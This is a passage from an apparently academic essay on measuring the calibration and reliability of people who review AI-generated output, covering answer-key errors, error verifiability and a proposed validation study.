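Sinha and Pandey have no confidence ratings from the bookkeepers, so they treat quick decisions and few revisions as signs of confidence. But a person may also work quickly because she is bored or has a quota to meet. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment on AI-written assertions, programmers were faster when they accepted a wrong assertion than when they caught one, though they were about equally sure in both cases. An analyst who treated speed as a sign of confidence would wrongly conclude that they were surer when they missed the error.

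Sinha and Pandey also define calibration as correcting the AI when, and only when, it is wrong. A reviewer who does this has a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0, so she is perfectly accurate whatever her confidence. Reviewers A, B and C are equally accurate, so this definition can't show that only A's confidence is informative.

The survival rate, the share of a reviewer's rejections that stood, measures only part of accuracy. It leaves out the 71% of events in which the reviewer confirmed the AI's work, where any missed errors would be. Someone who corrected one blatant mistake and confirmed 99 other mistakes would have a survival rate of 100%. A correction also survives if nobody looks at it again.

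The gap between 99.2% and 5.2% comes in large part from how Sinha and Pandey formed the groups. They split the pairs by survival, so one group was bound to have a higher rate than the other. The split doesn't explain why the lower rate was as low as 5.2%, or why that group had the better profile.

A shortage of corrections might explain both. Elsewhere in the paper, the survival rate for reviewers at every level of experience is between 98.5% and 99.4%. If only 5.2% of the "overconfident" group's corrections survived, that group can have made at most about 1.6% of all corrections, or the overall rate would be below 98.5%. Yet the group contains 16% of the pairs. Many of these pairs may have made only one or two corrections, in which case a single reversal would reduce their survival rate to zero or 50%. Sinha and Pandey don't report how many corrections each group made.

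Pairs with few corrections would also tend to get a high profile score, because they have long runs of confirmations. A reviewer who waits a minute, confirms every item and never goes back gets the maximum score of 100. If 29% of the items are wrong and they occur at random, a reviewer who corrects exactly those items loses 15 points for inconsistency, because her runs of identical decisions last about 2.4 items on average. The profile therefore penalizes the behaviour that Sinha and Pandey define as ideal. The group they called overconfident may consist largely of people who rarely corrected anything.

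Their claim that calibration is a stable trait has similar weaknesses. It is based on survival rates that were about the same for new and experienced reviewers. But rates of around 99% leave almost no room for improvement, and they wouldn't show whether experienced reviewers had learned to catch more errors. The analysis also classifies pairs of reviewers and clients, and each reviewer is in more than seven pairs on average, so the same person could be an "expert" for one client and "overconfident" for another. Evidence for a personal trait would have to show that a reviewer's results were similar across clients.

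### What work records can still offer

The warning about decisiveness holds despite these problems. Quick, consistent decisions with few revisions could come from a reviewer who recognises the right answer at once or from one who doesn't check the output. No choice of weights can distinguish the two without information about who was right. Sinha and Pandey themselves say that employers must never use such behaviour to assess individuals without a measure of outcomes.

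Once outcomes were added, the behavioural part of the profile contributed little. Its correlation with catching errors in difficult cases was only 0.07. Sinha and Pandey also estimated how much each of 120 pairs improved the system's later categorisations, and found that the estimates were related only to how many items the pair had labelled (r = 0.24). The system learns from a majority vote among reviewers, so removing one person rarely changes the result. They report this as a limit on what their data can show about individuals.

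Their analysis of the AI used data that was missing for the people. They trained a separate model to state the probability that a reviewer would confirm each categorisation, then compared these probabilities with what reviewers did. The expected calibration error was 0.037. They could calculate it because every prediction had both a stated probability and an outcome, although the outcome was whether a reviewer agreed, not whether the categorisation was correct. An employer could collect the same two things for reviewers by asking them to rate their confidence in a random sample of their verdicts, including confirmations, and having experts check that sample.

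## Validating a measure for real oversight

An employer who tests a reviewer wants to know whether others can rely on her verdicts when she is sure and should look again when she isn't. The *validity* of a score is the degree to which it measures what people say it measures and supports the use they make of it. Rahnev's corruption test showed that the usual indices fall when confidence ratings become less informative, but an index could pass that test and still be useless for choosing reviewers. To get from a test score to a claim about oversight, the employer has to accept five premises:

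1. The answer key is right.
2. The score belongs to the reviewer and not to the particular outputs in the test.
3. The ability is general, so it carries over to other kinds of output.
4. The test resembles the work.
5. The score predicts something useful that accuracy alone doesn't.

An employer who makes a narrower claim needs fewer premises. For example, one who tests people on contract summaries and hires them to check contract summaries does not have to assume that the ability is general. The other four premises are harder to avoid.

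### Errors in the answer key

Suppose a perfectly calibrated reviewer takes a test in which 10% of the labels in the key are wrong at random. When she is 95% sure, she really is right 95% of the time, but she appears to be right only 86% of the time. That figure is the sum of 0.95 × 0.90, for right verdicts that meet a right label, and 0.05 × 0.10, for wrong verdicts that happen to match a wrong one. If a share e of the labels is wrong,

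apparent share right = e + (1 − 2e) × true share right.

If 10% of the labels in the answer key are wrong, a calibrated reviewer appears to be right 70% of the time when she is 75% confident, and 54% of the time when she is 55% confident. The wrong labels therefore make her look overconfident, most of all when she is surest. They also lower measured discrimination. Reviewer A's AUROC2 would drop from 0.71 to 0.65, and her accuracy from 75% to 70%.

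A researcher who knew e could solve the equation for the true share. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which looks for wrong labels in test image collections, similarly corrects for a human checker's mistakes. On control images with known labels, the checker never called a correct label wrong but called 29% of the wrong labels correct. The correction therefore divides the observed share of wrong labels by 0.71, so 20% becomes 28%. But the checker reached a decision on only 29 control images, and the 29% error rate apparently reflects four mistakes on 14 wrong labels. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 8% to 58%, which would put the corrected share between 22% and 48%.

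Errors in real answer keys are seldom random, either. They cluster among the items that test-takers seem to get wrong, because a wrong key marks a right answer as a mistake. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems in which automatic tests check whether an AI's code works. The audit covered 27.6% of the set, chosen from problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of the audited problems, flawed tests rejected working code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, another OpenAI review found flaws in about 30% of the tasks in a related set, SWE-Bench Pro.

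Planting errors makes the answer key reliable only for the outputs that contain them. An output labeled sound may still have a flaw that nobody noticed. If 10 of 100 such outputs do, a reviewer who finds eight of these flaws is marked as raising eight false alarms, probably with high confidence. Better reviewers lose more points this way because they find more of the unnoticed flaws.

Such flaws survive because checking takes time. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard questions for AI models, asked experts to review the submitted questions and expected each review to take three to five minutes. Reviewers could skip verifying an answer if solving the question would take more than five minutes. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition, found that faults in the original had distorted the reported accuracy and calibration of AI models.

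Some questions have no agreed answer. *HLE-Verified* keeps disputed items in a separate set, and a researcher testing reviewers could do the same and report results with and without them. Dropping these items would make the answer key more reliable, but it would also remove the cases in which reviewers most need to know that they might be wrong.

Expert agreement is the usual stand-in for truth. *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models choose what a given character would do, had three outside experts answer 176 of its questions without seeing the key. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 questions, and two did on the other 19. A fourth expert upheld the key on all 19, but was less independent because they compared the keyed answer with the other options. These results are good evidence against careless labelling but weaker evidence that the answers are true, because experts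 with the same training can share a mistake.

Epping and colleagues show that agreement can fail badly when flaws are rare. In one experiment they reanalysed, students looked for cancerous cells in photographs, only 10% of which showed one. On average, the students missed 51.1% of these cells, and the majority verdict of seven students missed even more. If 80% of students overlook a particular cell, a majority of seven will overlook it about 97% of the time. In an answer key built from such votes, that cell would be labelled healthy, and any student who caught it would be scored as raising a false alarm.

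Some kinds of work have better answer keys. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program, if someone has correctly specified what the proof or program should do. For other work, later events may show which answers were right. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists on breast X-rays. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and at least two further years without signs of disease had confirmed the healthy cases. In AI oversight, however, the AI may have changed by the time the outcome is known.

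Where a few items have secure labels, researchers can also model the errors in the rest. In their field experiment, Epping and colleagues collected probabilities that a cell was cancerous and corrected them with a formula fitted to images with known answers:

log odds after correction = α × (log odds before correction) + β.

Here α stretches or shrinks the probabilities and β shifts them all in the same direction. Epping and colleagues applied the formula to each person's probabilities and then to averages over nine people. When cancerous cells were rare in the feedback images too, the corrected averages missed about 9% of cancerous cells, compared with 28% for yes-or-no votes. They wrongly flagged about 3% of healthy cells.

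None of this helps when an output is too hard for anyone available to check, and a researcher can test only consistency. Katyal and Fleming describe an experiment in which hungry people chose between snacks and later stated what they would pay for each. Their choices matched these prices better when they had been highly confident. Similarly, a researcher could show reviewers the same outputs some weeks later and see whether they repeat their confident verdicts more often than their doubtful ones. This test can expose poor confidence ratings, but someone who confidently makes the same mistake twice would still pass.

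### Some errors are easier to recognise than others

Even with a perfect answer key, the same reviewer can score high on one AI's errors and low on another's. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) call the relevant property *error verifiability*, meaning how well an AI's justification for its answer helps a reader judge whether the answer is right.

Their measure starts with a verdict on the bare answer and a second verdict on the answer with its justification. An answer counts as "easy" if the first verdict was right and "hard" if it was wrong. This gives four groups: right and easy, right and hard, wrong and easy, and wrong and hard. If v is the share of right second verdicts within a group, the measure is the plain average:

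v_bal = ¼ (v_right,easy + v_right,hard + v_wrong,easy + v_wrong,hard).

Someone who accepts everything scores 0.5 however good the AI is, because they judge all the right answers correctly and none of the wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of questions, with three other AI models as raters. These are the results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects:

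| Model | Answers right | Easy wrong answers caught | Hard wrong answers caught | v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56% | 84% | 48% | 0.65 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62% | 66% | 33% | 0.63 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 63% | 84% | 32% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 | 71% | 57% | 43% | 0.64 |
| Grok-4 | 72% | 20% | 7% | 0.54 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77% | 35% | 17% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 28% | 5% | 0.56 |

The same raters caught most of the weakest model's errors but few of those made by the three models at the bottom of the table. With Grok-4, they accepted 80% of the wrong answers they had rejected before seeing the justification. The procedure may explain part of that reversal, because the raters could reason in writing about bare answers but had to judge justified ones immediately.

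Zhu and colleagues describe the decline as consistent across all five sets, but their figures contain an exception. On competition mathematics, Llama4-Maverick was right 90% of the time and still had the highest v_bal of the seven models, at 0.83, so a better model's errors aren't necessarily harder to recognise.

The cause is also uncertain. A stronger model may argue more persuasively for its mistakes, or it may make mistakes only on harder questions, where any rater would struggle. One comparison follows a single model, Tulu3.1-8B, through training. After training on preferences between answers, raters caught 60% of its hard wrong answers on school arithmetic, down from 72%. But the model's accuracy rose from 66% to 82% at the same step, so its remaining errors probably came from harder problems.

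The only human participants were nineteen students in a small study, who judged answers to mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time with the bare answer and 80.9% with the justification. With 152 verdicts in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance. The students agreed moderately well with the AI raters, which supports using such raters for mathematics. The study didn't test whether AI raters also stand in well for people on factual questions.

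If the pattern holds for people, a reviewer's score is valid only for a limited time. An employer might hire someone who catches 60% of one model's errors, replace the model, and find that she now catches 20%, though she hasn't changed. The best solution is to keep part of the test fixed. If half of the outputs stay the same from year to year and half come from the current model, a drop on only the new half shows that the errors have changed, while a drop on both halves suggests that the reviewer has. Reviewers' rankings may stay valid longer than their scores if the people who were best at catching the old errors are also best at catching the new ones.

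The kind of flaw matters as well as the model that made it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal work, points out that a reviewer can check an invented citation on the page but can discover a missing controlling case only by redoing the research. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. People may differ from AI systems here. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of either. A test should still contain both kinds of flaw in known proportions and report the results for each separately.

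### From dots and word lists to contracts and code

Most of what researchers know about the statistical behaviour of confidence scores comes from judgements that take a second or two, such as which of two patches holds more dots. Katyal and Fleming trace this to the influence of vision research on the field. They warn that researchers can end up studying a measure instead of the ability behind it. Whether results from dot tasks apply to judgements about contracts depends partly on whether people who know when they are right in one domain also know it in another.

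Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, gave 181 people four tasks: remembering word pairs, answering general-knowledge questions, comparing numbers of dots, and mentally rearranging letters and digits. Each had 40 two-choice items with a confidence rating after every answer. Using a hierarchical model, the researchers estimated how strongly M-ratios correlated between tasks:

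| Pair of tasks | Correlation, hierarchical model | 95% interval | Correlation, separate M-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and dots | 0.28 | −0.03 to 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Word pairs and knowledge | 0.41 | 0.14 to 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Word pairs and rearranging | 0.44 | 0.24 to 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Dots and knowledge | 0.69 | 0.36 to 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Dots and rearranging | 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Knowledge and rearranging | 0.41 | 0.16 to 0.65 | 0.12 |

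The two columns of correlations are less contradictory than they look, because an M-ratio from 40 items is so noisy that even a strong true correlation would shrink to about the size in the last column. The hierarchical model estimates what the correlation would be without that noise, but with very wide intervals. The last column is the relevant one for an employer, because a person's actual score on one short test barely predicts their score on another.

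Reviewers also face a different kind of question from the people in that experiment, who always chose between two options on the screen. Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, ran three online experiments with about 100 people each. When people chose between two patterns in both a visual task and a memory task, their M-ratios in the two tasks correlated at 0.31. When they instead saw one pattern in the memory task and judged whether it had appeared before, the correlation was 0.07. When they saw a single pattern in both tasks, it was 0.09.

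Accepting or rejecting one AI output is a single-pattern judgement. Lee and colleagues suspect that "no" answers cause the problem, because people have to judge how sure they are that something is absent. A reviewer who finds no flaw and accepts the output is in the same position. The evidence is only suggestive, because the drop from 0.31 to 0.07 was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.04) but wouldn't have been on the usual two-sided test. Lee and colleagues recommend offering two options wherever possible. A test could do this by showing a sound and a flawed version side by side and asking which is flawed, but few reviewers get to make that comparison at work.

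Other results are mixed. *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition* found that metacognitive efficiency in memory correlated with that in perception among adults of all ages. *Confidence in visual detection, familiarity and recollection judgments is preserved in schizophrenia* found no correlation between detection and memory tasks. *Explaining Individual Differences in Metacognitive Monitoring* cites a study closer to everyday knowledge, in which eight- and nine-year-olds' self-monitoring in arithmetic and spelling correlated at 0.42, while younger children showed no such link.

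Even if people keep their rank from one task to another, their scores may change. In *Metacognitive Domains Are Not Aligned along a Dimension of Internal-External Information Source*, the same people had an average M-ratio of 0.65 in a task that combined vision and movement and 1.38 in a memory task. An M-ratio of 0.8 could therefore be good for one kind of material and poor for another. It is safest to test reviewers on the material they will check and to treat claims about "AI oversight" in general as unproved.

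### The test and the job

Planted errors may differ from natural ones even when the material is suitable. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. A partial remedy is to sample real errors that experts have found, count them by type (invented facts, wrong sums, omissions and so on), and plant errors in the same proportions. This still leaves out errors that experts miss.

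The share of flawed outputs is a larger problem, and Evans and colleagues measured its effect on professionals at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3 to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

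| | At work, about 1% cancers | In the laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

Seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed at work were found by all six laboratory readers. The criterion moved as the research on rare targets predicts. With only 50 cases of each kind, the fall in d′ could be due to chance. But the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, because the radiologists in the laboratory also knew that they were taking a test and that no patient depended on them.

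That knowledge can change behaviour too. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five experienced readers in a laboratory flagged between 18.5% and 34.0% of cases when there was no limit on how many they could flag. The Australian benchmark for a first screening is 10%. The readers' expectations about the number of cancers may explain some of the excess. Designers can reduce this uncertainty by disclosing the proportion, as in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, where readers were told that about half of the cases were malignant. Readers then share an expectation, but it is still the wrong one for a job where flaws are rare.

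The most convincing reply is to run the test during real work, as Evans and colleagues did. They suggest that hospitals could routinely insert test cases to monitor quality. This should be easier with AI output, since software can add a flawed answer to a reviewer's queue and remove it after the verdict. Reviewers would know that this happens sometimes but not when. The measure would be less precise, however, because the employer can insert only a few flaws if they are to stay rare. It may therefore take a year to assess a team and far longer to assess one person.

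Asking people how confident they are may change their verdicts. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, had people decide which of two squares held more dots. Accuracy was 79.2% when people gave only a verdict and 79.8% when they rated their confidence afterwards. It fell to 71.3% when they gave both at once by choosing among "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right".

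This result conflicts with Guggenmos's finding that scores are more reliable when people give their verdict and confidence together, which favoured using a single slider. But the dots were visible for only 160 milliseconds, so people were judging a fading impression, whereas an AI's answer stays on the screen. Until someone compares the two formats on real outputs, asking for a separate rating after the verdict is safer, because a reliable score is of little use if asking for it makes reviewers worse at judging the output.

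The wording of a confidence rating may also affect performance. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, found that an irrelevant rating affected performance if it contained the word "confident", and that confidence ratings no longer did so when the word was removed. A question such as "How likely is it that your verdict is right?" avoids the word. A control group that gives no ratings would show whether any effect remains.

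### A study that could validate the score

There is little evidence that confidence scores predict anything outside the laboratory. *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* cites a study in which people with higher metacognitive efficiency made better judgements about risks such as COVID-19 vaccination. *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations* cites several studies that link metacognition in simple visual tasks to people's readiness to consider evidence against their beliefs. A reviewer needs that readiness, but these findings don't concern missed errors at work. Sinha and Pandey had work records showing whether bookkeepers' corrections survived, but no confidence ratings, so their data can't be used to test whether confidence scores predict performance at work.

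A validation study would need both. It could recruit 200 people who check AI-written answers to customers' questions about their insurance policies. These answers suit the study because each takes only a minute or two to check, and an expert can settle most disputes by reading the policy.

Each reviewer takes two tests about four weeks apart. Each test has 100 answers, half of them flawed, and reviewers know this proportion. They judge whether each answer is flawed, then state the probability that their verdict is right. The tests have no answers in common, so reviewers can't get similar scores by remembering answers from the first test. Half of the reviewers take the tests in the opposite order.

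For the next three months, the reviewers do their normal work and rate each verdict in the same way. Experts then recheck two samples of each reviewer's acceptances, the 200 she was least sure of and 200 drawn at random, without knowing which sample each answer came from. The study concentrates on acceptances because those answers reach customers.

The random sample is necessary because a bad reviewer leaves errors everywhere. In the example from the first section, the 60 verdicts that Reviewer A was least sure of contained 27 errors. Any 60 verdicts from someone who guesses would contain about 30, so a simple count would rank the guesser above A. Subtracting the number of errors in a random sample of the same size gives A 12 extra errors and the guesser none. These extra errors are the benefit of knowing where the reviewer had doubts, and they are what the test score should predict:

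extra errors found = b₀ + b₁ × M-ratio + b₂ × d′ + b₃ × mean confidence + b₄ × error rate at work.

The study mainly tests whether b₁ is positive, which would mean that a reviewer with a higher M-ratio gives more useful warnings than a colleague who is equally accurate, equally confident on average and equally error-prone at work. As in Guggenmos's analysis, the analyst takes the M-ratio from one session and d′ from the other, then swaps the sessions and averages the results.

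If 5% of accepted answers are flawed, a random sample of 200 contains about 10 errors. If a reviewer's doubts are informative, the 200 accepted answers she was least sure of might contain 20. The difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about five errors from chance alone. If the true difference varies as much across reviewers, and Rahnev's reliability figures apply, a true correlation of 0.5 between M-ratio and this difference would appear as about 0.21. Detecting that with 80% power takes about 175 people, so a sample of 200 people leaves a little room for dropouts.

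The experts would have to recheck 80,000 answers, which would take about 2,700 hours at two minutes each. A large company might pay for that. For long pieces of code, where one check can take most of an hour, the study would be infeasible.

### Results that would count against the measure

The researchers should state in advance which results would count against the score, such as a near-zero correlation between the two sessions. In that case, the M-ratio would describe only how a person did on a particular day, and an employer would have no reason to use it months later.

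Another is a b₁ close to zero with a narrow interval around it. Suppose the interval for a reviewer one standard deviation above average runs from one fewer to one more error caught per 200 rechecks. Even one more error caught would hardly justify using the test. An interval from one fewer to three more would be inconclusive, and the researchers shouldn't report it as a failure or as a promising trend.

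The M-ratio might also stop predicting extra errors once the analyst controls for d′ and mean confidence. An employer could then use accuracy instead, which takes fewer judgements to measure. Similarly, confidence ratings would be unnecessary if experts could find as many errors without them, by rechecking the longest answers or those the reviewer had accepted fastest.

Some failures would narrow the claim without refuting it. If the score predicted how well reviewers' doubts point to wrong sums but not to omissions, the employer should use it only for work where wrong sums are the main risk. If a control group that gave no ratings reached noticeably different verdicts, the results would apply only to workplaces that collect ratings. If the score stopped predicting how well doubts point to errors when the employer changed its AI model, the employer would have to repeat the validation with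 each new model or stop using the score.
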